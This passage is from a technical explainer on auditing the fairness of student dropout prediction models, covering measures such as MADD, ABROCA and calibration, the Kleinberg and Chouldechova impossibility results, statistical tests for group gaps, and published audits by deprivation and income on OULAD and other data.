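Borchers and Baker therefore class MADD with demographic parity and ABROCA with equalised odds. The objection to demographic parity also applies to MADD. Verger and colleagues treat a MADD near 0 as the fair result, but in the example MADD is 0.8 even though the scores are exactly right. With base rates of 40% and 60%, MADD could only reach 0 if at least one group were given wrong scores.

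MADD also doesn't depend on how far apart two scores are. If every student in one group scored 0.50 and every student in the other scored 0.51, MADD would be 2, the same as for scores of 0 and 1. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.1 would reduce it to 0. Verger and colleagues report that rounding steps between 0.01 and 0.1 made little difference in their experiments. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) proposes a related measure, ABCC, that avoids this problem. ABCC is the area between the two groups' cumulative curves, which plot the share of students at or below each score. It is 0.01 for the 0.50 and 0.51 groups and 0.2 in the example.

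On real data, MADD can show a large gap where ABROCA shows a small one. Verger and colleagues trained four simple models to predict pass or fail on one OULAD social science course, excluding students who withdrew, and split the students at the 50% deprivation band. Logistic regression had a MADD of 1.85 but an ABROCA of only 0.03. A decision tree had the same ABROCA and a MADD of 0.85. A likely explanation for the logistic regression result is that deprivation was one of only eight inputs. If the model moved one group's scores up or down together, the distributions would separate while the order within each group stayed almost the same. Verger and colleagues also label the bands below 50% "less deprived", which is probably the wrong way round. Correcting the labels would not change MADD or ABROCA, only the conclusion about which group the model favoured.

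Another way to use the scores directly is to compare average scores among students with the same outcome. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, call these averages generalised error rates, because they reduce to the ordinary rates when every score is 0 or 1:

generalised false-alarm rate = average score among completers

generalised missed-student rate = average of (1 − score) among non-completers

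The less deprived completers have an average score of (480 × 0.2 + 120 × 0.7) / 600 = 0.30, and the more deprived completers 0.50. The generalised missed-student rates are 0.45 and 0.333. These rates need no threshold, so they suit a comparison of whole models. But they also reflect score differences that no student would notice. For example, raising a completer's score from 0.1 to 0.3 counts as a worse error even if staff contact nobody below 0.5.

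### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between scores and outcomes. A model is calibrated for a group if, among that group's students with a score of s, a fraction s do not complete:

P(does not complete | score = s, group) = s, for every s

Real scores take too many values to check one at a time, so auditors usually sort students into bins of similar scores and average the discrepancies:

calibration error = Σ (students in bin / students in group) × |share who do not complete − average score in bin|

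The calibration error is 0 for both groups in the example. For the imaginary third group it is 0.6 × |0.2 − 0.1| + 0.4 × |0.7 − 0.4| = 0.18, so calibration error detects the fault that AUC and ABROCA do not. Because the formula uses absolute differences, it does not show whether the scores are too high or too low, which determines whether a group is over-flagged or under-flagged. The same calculation without the absolute signs shows the direction.

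A calibrated model may still be useless. Suppose a model gave every less deprived student a score of 0.4 and every more deprived student 0.6, the base rates of their groups. In both groups the calibration error would be 0 and the AUC 0.5, and ABROCA would be 0. A threshold of 0.5 would flag every more deprived student and no one else. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, defends calibration as important to fairness but accepts that it is not sufficient, because a calibrated process may still be too inaccurate or its threshold may be badly placed.

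The original example, with scores of 0.2 and 0.7 and a threshold of 0.5, gives these results:

| Measure | Less deprived | More deprived | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Detection rate | 70% | 93.3% | 23.3 points |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Average odds difference | | | 0.317 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.083 |
| ABROCA | | | 0.123 |
| MADD (0 to 2) | | | 0.8 |
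| Generalised false-alarm rate | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Generalised missed-student rate | 0.45 | 0.333 | 0.117 |
| Share of flagged students who do not complete | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Why the gaps cannot all be zero

The best-known results on this conflict came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS and several researchers replied that a given score corresponded to the same risk of reoffending for both groups, and both sides' figures were correct.

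Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed why such disputes are nearly unavoidable. Applied to dropout prediction, their three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that non-completers have the same average score in both groups, and that completers do too. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal dropout rates. They also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of those two cases.

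The result follows because calibrated scores in a group add up to its number of non-completers, so any risk assigned to completers means an equal amount is missing from non-completers. In the less deprived group, a perfect model would assign all 400 points of risk to the 400 non-completers. The model in the example assigns 180 points to the 600 completers, an average of 0.30 each. That leaves 220 points for the non-completers, an average shortfall of 0.45 each. In the more deprived group, the misplaced total is 200 points, which averages 0.50 across 400 completers and 0.333 across 600 non-completers.

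Now suppose both groups had the same average error e among completers and the same average shortfall m among non-completers. The less deprived group would need 600e = 400m and the more deprived group 400e = 600m. Both equations hold only if e and m are zero, in other words if the model makes no errors. The argument uses nothing beyond the fact that each group's scores add up to its number of non-completers, so even a model that is right only on average for each group cannot escape it. Pleiss and colleagues give the general form, with b for the base rate:

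generalised missed-student rate = (1 − b)/b × generalised false-alarm rate

They also show that randomly replacing some students' scores with their group's average can sometimes equalise one of the two rates across groups while keeping the scores calibrated, but doing so would not close either gap in this example.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a companion result about flags. Let v be the share of flagged students who do not complete. Counting the flagged students in a group leads to

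false-alarm rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × detection rate

The false-alarm rate is (0.4/0.6) × (0.3/0.7) × 0.7 = 0.20 for the less deprived group and (0.6/0.4) × (0.3/0.7) × 0.933 = 0.60 for the more deprived group. If a flag is right equally often in both groups (v is the same) but the base rates differ, the detection rates and the false-alarm rates cannot both be equal. In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so wherever v was equal, the detection rates or the false-alarm rates had to differ.

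When base rates differ, a calibrated model cannot have equal generalised error rates across groups, but it can sometimes have equal ordinary ones. People often leave out this distinction when they summarise the two theorems. Suppose the more deprived group had 500 students with a score of 0.84 and 500 with a score of 0.36, again exactly right. At a threshold of 0.5, the detection rate is 420 of 600, or 70%, and the false-alarm rate is 80 of 400, or 20%, the same as in the less deprived group. But 84% of flagged students drop out in the more deprived group, compared with 70% in the less deprived group, and the completers' average scores are 0.456 and 0.30 respectively. An auditor who finds equal error rates at one threshold has not refuted Kleinberg or Chouldechova, and should expect a gap on some other measure.

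How large the unavoidable gaps are depends on how accurate the model is. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an exact relation for any model whose scores are calibrated over all students together:

weighted gap in average scores + weighted gap in calibration = mean squared error × (group's share of non-completers − group's share of completers)

They call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. In the example, the mean squared error is 0.19. The more deprived group makes up 60% of non-completers and 40% of completers, so the budget is 0.19 × 0.2 = 0.038. All of it comes from the gaps in average scores, and none from miscalibration: 0.12 × 0.117 for non-completers plus 0.12 × 0.20 for completers, where 0.12 is the weight that the formula gives each outcome. A model that gave all 2,000 students a score of 0.5 would have no gap in average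 scores. But its mean squared error would be 0.25 and its budget 0.05, all of it from miscalibration, because the true risks are 40% and 60%. Making a model more accurate reduces the total, and changes that don't affect accuracy can only move unfairness from one form to another. Gaps in opposite directions offset each other in the relation, so a total of zero would not prove that every gap was zero.

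The theorems do not determine which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one. The argument for calibration is that scores should mean the same thing for everyone. *Fairness in machine learning* also argues against equal false-alarm rates, because equalising them requires a lower threshold for the group with the lower base rate, regardless of that group's interests. In the example, a university would have to flag less deprived students with a score of 0.2, and if places were limited, these students would displace others with a score of 0.7. On the other side, the 400 more deprived students who would have completed have done nothing to deserve an average score of 0.50 when their less deprived counterparts average 0.30.

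The stakes also differ from those in court. Chouldechova's analysis of harm concerns cases where a high score brings a harsher penalty, and she notes that some risk scores exist to direct help. A dropout flag is mostly meant to help. Gardner and colleagues go further, saying that the prediction itself is neither good nor bad for the student, which seems too generous where a flag carries stigma. Still, because the flag is mostly meant to help, a high false-alarm rate for deprived students is a smaller injustice here than in court, and a high missed-student rate is a larger one. For dropout prediction, calibration seems the better condition to require, with the error gaps reported beside it.

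### Why a lower AUC need not mean a worse model

In the example, the AUC is 0.75 for the less deprived group and 0.667 for the more deprived group. An audit will tend to conclude that the model works less well for the more deprived group, which is true in the sense that it separates those students less well. But the scores don't need correcting. Most students in the more deprived group have the same score, 0.7, and a model cannot rank students with the same score. The less deprived group is split more evenly between 0.2 and 0.7, which makes its non-completers easier to tell apart from its completers.

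Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that this is general. Even the best model that the available information allows will normally perform differently across groups whose data differ, however large and representative the dataset. A good model should therefore not be expected to have equal AUCs across groups. The example is what they call covariate shift, in which students with the same characteristics have the same chance of completing in either group, but the groups contain different proportions of each kind of student.

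They propose a check in which an auditor reweights all the students to match the group's mix of scores, recomputes the measure, and compares the result with the group's own value. Of the 2,000 students in the example, 40% have a score of 0.2 and 60% have 0.7. Reweighting them to the more deprived group's mix of 20% and 80% gives an AUC of 0.667, the same as that group's own AUC, so the difference in mix accounts for the whole gap.

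Passing the check does not prove that the model is as good as it could be, and Pfohl and colleagues warn that a badly fitted model can also pass. Suppose that half of the 800 more deprived students with a score of 0.7 work full-time, and that 95% of them do not complete, compared with 45% of the other half. The score of 0.7 is right on average for the 800, so it is calibrated and the reweighting detects no problem. A model that included working hours would give the two halves scores of 0.95 and 0.45, and the group's AUC would rise from 0.667 to 0.833, higher than the less deprived group's 0.75. The scores alone therefore cannot show whether a low AUC reflects the students' circumstances or information missing from the university's records.

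Hardt and colleagues proved a stronger version of this limit by constructing two situations with different causes. In one, the best score uses group membership or a proxy for it. In the other, the best score uses only a feature such as wealth, which differs between the groups and directly affects the outcome. The joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes is identical in both, so every measure in the table above would give the same values, even though most people would judge the two situations differently. The measures can locate a gap and give its size, but finding the cause takes other evidence.

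### Matching the measure to the use

When a university ranks students for scarce places, the most useful comparison is between subgroups' detection rates at the point where the places run out. Suppose there are 300 places for the 2,000 students in the example, about the 15% that Shaikhanova and colleagues recommend flagging. If the university draws lots among the 1,200 students who score 0.7, a quarter get a place, 100 of them less deprived and 200 more deprived. Places then go to 17.5% of the less deprived non-completers (70 of 400) and 23.3% of the more deprived ones (140 of 600). The gap is 6 points, compared with 23 points if everyone above 0.5 could have a place.

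AUC per group is useful background, but it averages over all thresholds, including those that would flag most students. Gardner and colleagues suggest restricting ABROCA to the range of thresholds that staff might use, which helps. Neither measure shows how a group fares on a list that mixes both groups, but an auditor can check this by computing AUC across groups. In the example, a more deprived non-completer outranks a less deprived completer 87% of the time (counting ties as half), but a less deprived non-completer outranks a more deprived completer only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Calibration also matters for the mixed list, because a group with understated scores ranks too low. The third group, with scores of 0.1 and 0.4, would get no places.

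When staff contact everyone above a fixed threshold, an auditor should report each group's detection rate and false-alarm rate at that threshold, along with the share flagged as a measure of workload. The gap in detection rates matters far more than the gap in false-alarm rates if a flag leads only to a text message, but the two deserve nearly equal attention if it leads to a compulsory meeting. MADD can be an early screen before outcomes are known, because the difference in share flagged at any threshold is at most half its value, but it cannot show that a model is unfair. Differences in base rates will produce some of these gaps even when the scores are right, so the auditor should also give each group's base rate and the share of its flagged students who did not complete.

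When staff see the probability itself, calibration within each group matters most. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if the same score means different risks in two groups, the person reading it has an incentive to treat the groups differently. A student in the third group with a score of 40% has a real risk of 70%. A tutor who learns that scores run low for this group has reason to read the same number differently for its students, and a tutor who never learns it may leave them without help. The signed calibration error, computed in bins, shows how far off the scores are and in which direction. Scores can be calibrated and still carry no information about individuals, so AUC per group should accompany it. Dashboards that show colours instead of numbers, as the Open University's does, need a coarser version of the same check. Among students with a red light, the share who go on to miss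 the next assignment should be about the same in every group.

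## Telling a real gap from sampling noise

The measured gap between two groups is almost never exactly zero, even when the model treats both groups identically. Each group's detection rate depends on which students happened to enrol and not complete that year, and another intake would have given slightly different rates. This chance variation is largest in small groups. *Beyond “Biased or Not”* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) simulated a classifier that got 10% of students wrong in every group, then measured the gap in the rate of missed students, meaning those wrongly predicted to complete (the paper calls these "false positives"). For a group of 10 students among 1,000, the middle 90% of measured gaps ran from 11.5 points in the small group's favour to 18.8 points against it. A real audit has only one dataset, so it sees only one gap from a range like this.

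### ABROCA when there is no gap

ABROCA cannot be negative, so when its true value is zero, chance can only raise the estimate, whereas a difference in detection rates can err in either direction.

Borchers and Baker measured this effect by simulation. They drew scores for two equal groups from the same distributions, with a true AUC of 0.8 in both groups and a true ABROCA of zero. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of the students, computed ABROCA on the other 20%, and repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size, from 500 to 100,000 students in total. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test students, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 test students, 97.5% of the values exceeded 0.03, so a researcher could easily conclude that a gap existed when there was none.

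The ABROCAs that Gardner's and Verger's teams published are about this small. The share of such a value that is due to chance depends on how many students were tested, so an ABROCA reported without that number is hard to interpret.

Borchers and Baker then made one group, one outcome, or both, 90% of the sample. Either imbalance made the chance values larger and more variable, and combining them had the strongest effect. The paper gives the total sample for this experiment as 3,000 in one place and 5,000 in another, so the test set had 600 or 1,000 students. With both imbalances, the small group would have only 6 or 10 students with the rarer outcome, and its ROC curve would rise in that many large steps. Outcome imbalance is less of a problem in OULAD, where the base rate is 53%, than it would be at a campus university where 10% of students leave.

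A significance test can also miss a real gap. In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) simulated true AUC gaps of 0.02 to 0.2 and counted how often a test detected them. With a test set of 1,000 students in two equal groups, the test reached the customary 80% detection rate only for gaps of 0.1 or more. Reaching that rate for a gap of 0.05 usually took well over 2,000 students. When the groups or outcomes were split 90 to 10, the test often missed even a gap of 0.1 with 2,000 students. Borchers notes that test sets in higher education rarely include more than 2,000 students.

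### Which records to hold back

An auditor should test the model on a later intake than the one it was trained on, because a university will use it to make predictions about future students. da Silva and colleagues instead split OULAD's registrations at random, 22,815 for training and 9,778 for testing, and both sets included students from all 22 presentations (runs of a course). As they acknowledge, this shows how well a model predicts for other students on the same runs, not on a new one. A gap could widen on a new run if, for example, a changed first assignment made the model's inputs less informative for one group.

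*When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of engineering students, comes closer by holding out each entry cohort in turn. But when it holds out an early cohort, the model trains on students who enrolled later. A stricter test would train the model only on earlier runs. OULAD's courses start on four dates, so an auditor can train on the first three and test on the last.

Information from the test period can still get into the model through data preparation. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) lists processing all cohorts together before splitting them as a common cause. Averages used for scaling or for filling in missing values should therefore come from the training runs alone. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* adds that analysts should remove all data from after the scoring date before joining or totaling anything, since later assessment results in particular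 make "early" predictions look better than they are.

All of one student's records should also be in either the training set or the test set, not split between them, as in *The CAPIRE Curriculum Graph* (2025). OULAD has 3,808 more registrations than students, and da Silva and colleagues split it by registration in their simulation study. When 70% of registrations are randomly assigned to training, a student with two registrations has a 42% chance of having one in each set. The model is then tested on someone whose background and habits it has already learned from, which inflates its measured accuracy, mostly for repeat students.

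These two rules conflict for anyone who failed a course in 2013 and took it again in 2014. Removing these students from the test set would remove the repeat students the audit needs. Removing their earlier registrations from the training data is better, although it makes the test slightly harder than real use, where the university would have trained on those records.

### An interval for the gap

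A detection rate p measured on n non-completers has a standard error of

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose a model flags 20 of 40 non-completers in a small group and 2,400 of 4,000 in a large one.

| Group | Non-completers | Detection rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 50% | 7.9 points |
| Large | 4,000 | 60% | 0.8 points |

The standard error of the difference is √(7.9² + 0.8²), or 7.9 points. The 95% interval for the 10-point gap is 10 ± 1.96 × 7.9, or −5.6 to 25.6 points, so the model may perform much worse for the small group than for the large one, or slightly better. Adding students to the large group would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 40 students in the small group. Choi and colleagues recommend Newcombe's method for differences between rates because it works better in small samples. Here it gives −4.9 to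 24.9 points, which leads to the same conclusion.

With the same figures, such an audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 22 points, or 2.8 standard errors. A true gap of 10 points would reach significance only about one time in four, and raising that to 80% would take roughly 200 non-completers in the small group.

AUC has no formula this simple, so auditors usually bootstrap the gap. They draw students at random, with replacement, from each group in the test set until the sample matches the group's original size, then recompute the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps forms the interval. Each draw should include all of a student's records, because two registrations by the same person are not independent. *FoMoH* (2025), a benchmark for models of hospital records, resampled observations instead of patients and warns that the resulting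 intervals may be too narrow for new patients.

Resampling gives too narrow an interval if the resamples are larger than the test set. Choi and colleagues used resampling on data from 3,630 students who had either graduated or dropped out, and found an AUC gap of 0.032 between women and men, with an interval of −0.004 to 0.069. But each resample contained 3,630 students, although only 30% of the students were in the test set. Resamples the size of the test set would have given an interval nearly twice as wide.

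This kind of bootstrap also treats the model as fixed, so it leaves out variation from retraining. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) audited models that predict a student's next result, not dropout. When they retrained their OULAD models from different random starting points, ABROCA changed by up to 0.005 for some characteristics.

ABROCA needs different treatment because it cannot be negative, so its bootstrap interval will almost never include zero, even when there is no real gap. Dang and colleagues compared OULAD students from the most deprived areas with those from areas of middling deprivation and found an ABROCA of 0.005, with an interval of 0.005 to 0.018. When they assigned students to the two groups at random, about 75% of the random groupings gave an ABROCA at least as large, so the observed gap could easily be sampling noise.

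### Shuffling the group labels

A permutation test checks whether a gap between groups could be sampling noise. The auditor keeps each student's score and outcome together, shuffles the group labels among the students, and recomputes the gap. Repeating this many times shows what gaps arise when group membership is unrelated to scores and outcomes. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one.

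Simply shuffling group labels is unreliable when base rates differ, as they usually do between deprived and better-off areas. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) simulated two groups of 200 with base rates of 80% and 20% and a detection rate of 90% in both. At the 5% level, the test should have found a gap 5% of the time, but it found one 12.2% of the time.

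The real groups have about 160 and 40 non-completers, so chance gaps between their detection rates have a standard error of 5.3 points. Shuffling group labels gives each group about 100 non-completers, which reduces the standard error to 4.2 points and makes chance gaps look surprising. A basic bootstrap did little better, wrongly flagging 10.8% of chance gaps. DiCiccio and colleagues divided each gap by its own standard error before comparing, which reduced that rate to 4.9%. A simpler remedy for detection rates is to shuffle group labels only among non-completers, so that each group keeps its true number of them. For ABROCA, the auditor can shuffle group labels separately among completers and non-completers.

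Choi and colleagues prefer intervals to p-values because people misread a large p-value as proof of fairness. That seems right for rates and AUC, but ABROCA still needs the permutation test because its interval cannot show whether a gap exists. A small p-value also doesn't mean that a gap is important. Dang and colleagues tested one model on nearly 18,000 pupils on Eedi, the British school mathematics platform, and found a gender ABROCA of only 0.004, with a p-value of 0.01.

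### Ten bands and thirteen regions

An auditor who compares each of ten deprivation bands with the rest, at the 5% level, has about a 40% chance of at least one false finding when no gaps exist. With thirteen regions, the chance is nearly 50%. (Both figures treat the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true.)

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of thirteen regions would need a p-value below 0.0038. This limits the risk of even one false finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and treats that result and all those before it as significant. Dang and colleagues applied this procedure to 44 tests. Age gaps on OULAD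 had looked significant for all four of their models, with p-values of 0.035 or less, but none were significant after the correction.

The usual p-value formula counts the real data as one of the shuffles, so a test with 200 shuffles can never produce a p-value below 1/201, or about 0.005. That is too high to pass the Bonferroni limit for thirteen regions, however large the gap. Using several thousand shuffles avoids the problem.

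Correcting for multiple tests also makes real gaps harder to find. *FairTree* (2026) reports that a permutation test had almost no chance of detecting moderate differences in simulations with Bonferroni correction and a smaller group of 50 to 250. Running fewer tests reduces this problem. Deprivation bands have a natural order, so one test for a trend across all ten can replace ten separate comparisons. Regions have no natural order, but an auditor can first run a single test of whether detection rates vary among them. An auditor who wants an interval for every region can use about 2.9 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, so that all thirteen intervals are likely to contain their true values at once.

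Analysts can also make many comparisons without noticing by trying several definitions of the outcome. Dang and colleagues found no deprivation gap on OULAD when they counted an assessment as successful if it scored at least 70. When they used the official pass mark of 40, all four models showed a gap, with p-values of 0.04 or less before correction. An auditor should choose the definition before seeing any gaps, or report the results for every definition tried.

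### Combinations of groups

A model might work adequately for repeat students and for students from deprived areas, but poorly for repeat students from deprived areas. Auditing each characteristic separately would not reveal this, so the combination needs its own test, which will include far fewer students.

Suppose an auditor holds back 6,500 OULAD registrations, about a fifth of the file. If 13% are repeat attempts, a third are from deprived areas, and the two are unrelated, about 280 registrations fall into both groups. If 53% of those end in non-completion, that gives about 150 non-completers, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 12 points. Splitting them by region leaves about 12 non-completers per region, and only gaps of around 40 points would be detectable.

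Some groups are too small for even the largest disadvantage to be statistically significant. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated minimum group sizes for comparing the share of each group that gets a favourable prediction. If a model gives 90% of people an unfavourable prediction, a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable predictions, before the difference is significant, because 35 people chosen at random would all get one 2.5% of the time (0.9 to the power 35). If being flagged for help is the favourable result and a university flags 15% of its students, the same reasoning gives a minimum group size of 23.

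Bootstrapping does not give reliable intervals for very small groups, although Choi and colleagues suggest it when nobody can collect more data. If a model missed all 6 non-completers in a group, every resample would show a detection rate of zero, and the interval would run from 0% to 0%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that intervals can be off-centre and too narrow in such cases, and recommends a Bayesian method when any count is in single digits. This method starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, then updates on the observed counts. For the 6 missed students, it gives a detection rate between 0.4% and 41%, a wide range that reflects how small the group is. Ferrara and colleagues switch to a method of this kind whenever any count being compared is below 30.

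### What to report when the evidence is too thin

Finding no significant gap is evidence of equality only if the study could have detected a gap large enough to matter. The audit with 40 non-completers would usually find no significant gap even if the model's detection rate for them were 10 percentage points lower.

An auditor can decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then check whether the confidence interval for the difference between groups excludes gaps of that size. If two groups of 4,000 non-completers each had detection rates of 60%, the interval would be about ±2 points, which would rule out a 5-point gap. That would support a claim that the model treats the groups about equally. If the interval includes both zero and the gap that would matter, the comparison is inconclusive.

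Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, take a similar approach to calibration audits in medicine. They test a group only if it has at least 100 observations and the model's scores predict at least 10 people with the outcome and 10 without. Because this rule does not use the actual outcomes, the results cannot influence which groups get tested. They list groups that fall short as "untested" and never merge them to reach the minimums. In a dropout audit, however, merging small categories seems acceptable if the auditor decides to do so beforehand.

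For an undecided group, the report should give the number of non-completers, the estimated gap, its interval, and the smallest gap the audit had a good chance of detecting. Staff can then see that an undecided result for a group of 12 is not a pass. Borchers suggests pooling data from several institutions, and a single university can pool several years if the model and the course have not changed much. But Choi and colleagues point out that collecting more data about small groups can mean more surveillance and less privacy for students who already have reason to distrust institutions.

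## What audits found for deprivation, income and family background

Few published audits compare students by income, deprivation or family background, and the size of the gaps depends heavily on the measure. AUC, which measures how well a model ranks students within each group, was at most about two points lower for poorer students, and home-area deprivation made little or no clear difference to it in OULAD. Gaps in error rates at a fixed threshold were larger. None of these audits published calibration errors by income or deprivation, so it is unclear whether a score of 0.4 means the same risk for a poor student as for a better-off one.

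### Financial need and first-generation students at an American university

In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) audited dropout models for a public university with nearly 150,000 students that accepts 86% of applicants. They analysed 93,457 residential students who started between 2012 and 2018 and, separately, 24,198 students on fully online degrees. They counted anyone who did not return the following autumn as a dropout.

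The models made their predictions at the end of the first term from 58 variables, such as high school grades, admission test scores, subject and first-term grades. Four of the variables were the protected attributes of gender, underrepresented minority status, first-generation college status and high financial need. Students had high financial need if their family's expected contribution, calculated from its federal aid application, was under $5,500.

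Yu and colleagues trained the models on earlier intakes and tested them on the 2018 intake, 14,275 residential and 6,939 online students. Dropout rates in that intake differed by background, though not always:

| Group | Residential dropout rate | Online dropout rate |
|---|---|---|
| High financial need | 17.0% | 45.8% |
| Lower financial need | 12.8% | 40.5% |
| First-generation | 17.9% | 43.7% |
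| Not first-generation | 13.5% | 44.1% |

The threshold was set so that the model would flag about the same share of students as had dropped out in the training years. Gradient boosting detected 54.1% of dropouts among residential students and 67.3% among online students, with false-alarm rates of 10.9% and 17.6%.

Among residential students, accuracy, detection rate and false-alarm rate all differed by financial need and by first-generation status, and the detection rate differed most. Among online students, only some of these gaps appeared. Yu and colleagues showed the gaps in a bar chart but did not state their size or direction in the text. With about 1,250 dropouts in the high-need residential group and 900 in the other, the margin of error on a detection gap is about 4 percentage points, so any gap distinguishable from chance must have been larger than that.

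High-need students drop out more often, so a shared threshold probably gives them both a higher detection rate and more false alarms. The accuracy gap is even less informative. The published rates imply that about 15% of the 2018 residential intake dropped out, so a rule that flagged nobody would have been right for 85% of students, slightly more than the model's 83.9%. For the same reason, a group with more dropouts will usually have lower accuracy.

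### With and without the protected attributes

Yu and colleagues trained every model twice, once with the four protected attributes and once without. The detection rate for residential students was 54.1% both times, and for online students it was 67.3% with the attributes and 67.1% without. None of the differences in overall performance was statistically significant.

The four attributes carried little information about dropout. A model given only these attributes and every combination of them explained almost none of the variation in dropout (a pseudo-R² of 0.006, where 0 means no explanatory power). The remaining inputs were not proxies for financial need or first-generation status, and only gender could be predicted from them to any real extent.

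The gaps between groups also stayed about the same. Yu and colleagues concluded this from overlapping error bars. Both versions of the model scored the same students, so comparing the versions student by student would have picked up smaller changes.

Including the attributes changed the order of the risk list slightly. Among the 6,939 online students, those with high need moved down by an average of 60 places and the others moved up by about 105. Among the 14,275 residential students, the largest shift was by family education, with first-generation students moving down 62 places and the rest moving up 27.

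Yu and colleagues regard this as a marginal gain in fairness because the groups with higher dropout rates received relatively lower risk rankings. That makes sense if a high risk score is a stigma, but if a flag brings help, the same shift gives high-need students lower priority for it although they drop out more often. The shift could also have corrected scores that were too high, if high-need students are more likely to persist than others with the same grades. Yu and colleagues did not report calibration by group, which would help to settle this. Their training method also gave dropouts extra weight, which raises residential students' scores above their true risk.

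Much of the work since 2021 has used public datasets, especially OULAD, and has paid more attention to sampling noise. However, it measures disadvantage more crudely, by the deprivation of a student's home area.

### Home-area deprivation in OULAD

Verger and colleagues compared students above and below the 50% deprivation band in two OULAD courses, one in the social sciences and one in science and technology.

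| Model | MADD, social science | ABROCA, social science | MADD, science | ABROCA, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.06 | 0.03 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.12 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Decision tree | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

All eight ABROCA values lie between 0.02 and 0.06. Chance produced values of about that size in simulations by Borchers and Baker, so these are weak evidence of any gap between groups in ranking.

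The MADDs are much larger, but chance inflates MADD too. Suppose a test set has 500 students in each group and the model spreads both groups evenly over the 101 possible scores. The true MADD is 0, but with only about five students per group at each score, the measured MADD would average about 0.5. Real scores bunch together, which reduces this effect, but a value of 0.47 could still be largely noise. The logistic regression's 1.85 is too large to be mostly noise.

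It is uncertain which group received the lower scores. In the social science course, three of the four models gave lower predicted chances of passing to the group that Verger and colleagues call less deprived. That label is probably reversed, which would mean the models gave deprived students the lower chances. But the group sizes do not fit this correction well. The group labelled less deprived holds 42% of students in one course and 47% in the other. If it were really the more deprived group, the bands below 50%, it should hold more than half, because OULAD as a whole leans towards deprived areas. The sample in which Hounzinhin and colleagues tried to erase deprivation from a model confirms this lean. Perhaps the researchers' code grouped the bands differently from their description. Until someone checks, the result shows that the scores differed but not whether deprived students received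 the lower ones.

The model's inputs included each student's total clicks over the whole course, so it also could not give early warnings. Because the data excluded withdrawn students, the results cover only passing and failing among those who stayed to the end.

Of the three characteristics tested, deprivation had the highest MADD in the social science course, averaged over the four models (1.18, against 1.13 for disability and 1.02 for gender), and the lowest in the science course (0.78, against 0.84 for disability and 0.89 for gender). Audit results from one course may not hold for another course at the same university.

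In 2026, Dang and colleagues published figures for three groups of bands. Their models predicted whether a student would score at least 70 on the next assessment.

| Home area | Test students | Assessments scoring 70 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Most deprived | 1,171 | 65.3% |
| Middle | 1,591 | 71.1% |
| Least deprived | 1,048 | 74.9% |

Marks rose steadily from the low bands to the high ones, which is further evidence that low bands mean deprived areas. All four models had an AUC of about 0.84. The gap in ranking between the most deprived and middle groups was negligible, with an ABROCA of 0.004 or 0.005, well within the range expected by chance.

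At the official pass mark of 40, where a deprivation gap did appear, ABROCA was between 0.032 and 0.039. Some of that rise is probably noise, because only about 4% of the assessments in the test set scored below 40, and rare outcomes inflate ABROCA. The agreement of all four models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Dang and colleagues tested them on the same students, so the results are not independent.

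The pass mark is nevertheless closer to what a university cares about than a score of 70, so the null result at 70 does not show that a dropout model would be fair. These models also made predictions only for assessments that students submitted, so the test leaves out students once they stop handing in work, which is the clearest sign of dropout.

Opoku and colleagues reported the only other OULAD comparison by deprivation in these audits. They found a small difference in true positive rates, but their group labels are probably reversed.

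### Family income measured directly

Dang and colleagues ran the same four kinds of model on data from Eedi, a mathematics platform, and compared the results for pupils who qualify for free school meals or extra school funding with the results for other pupils. The models predicted whether a pupil would answer the next question correctly, using only the pupil's earlier answers.

The test compared 1,702 eligible pupils, who answered 52.9% of questions correctly, with 5,085 others, who answered 60.0% correctly. AUC was 1.8 points lower for eligible pupils in three of the four models and 2.3 points lower in the fourth, AKT. The ABROCAs ranged from 0.018 to 0.023, and none of the 200 random shuffles of the group labels produced one as large, so the gap in ranking is real but small.

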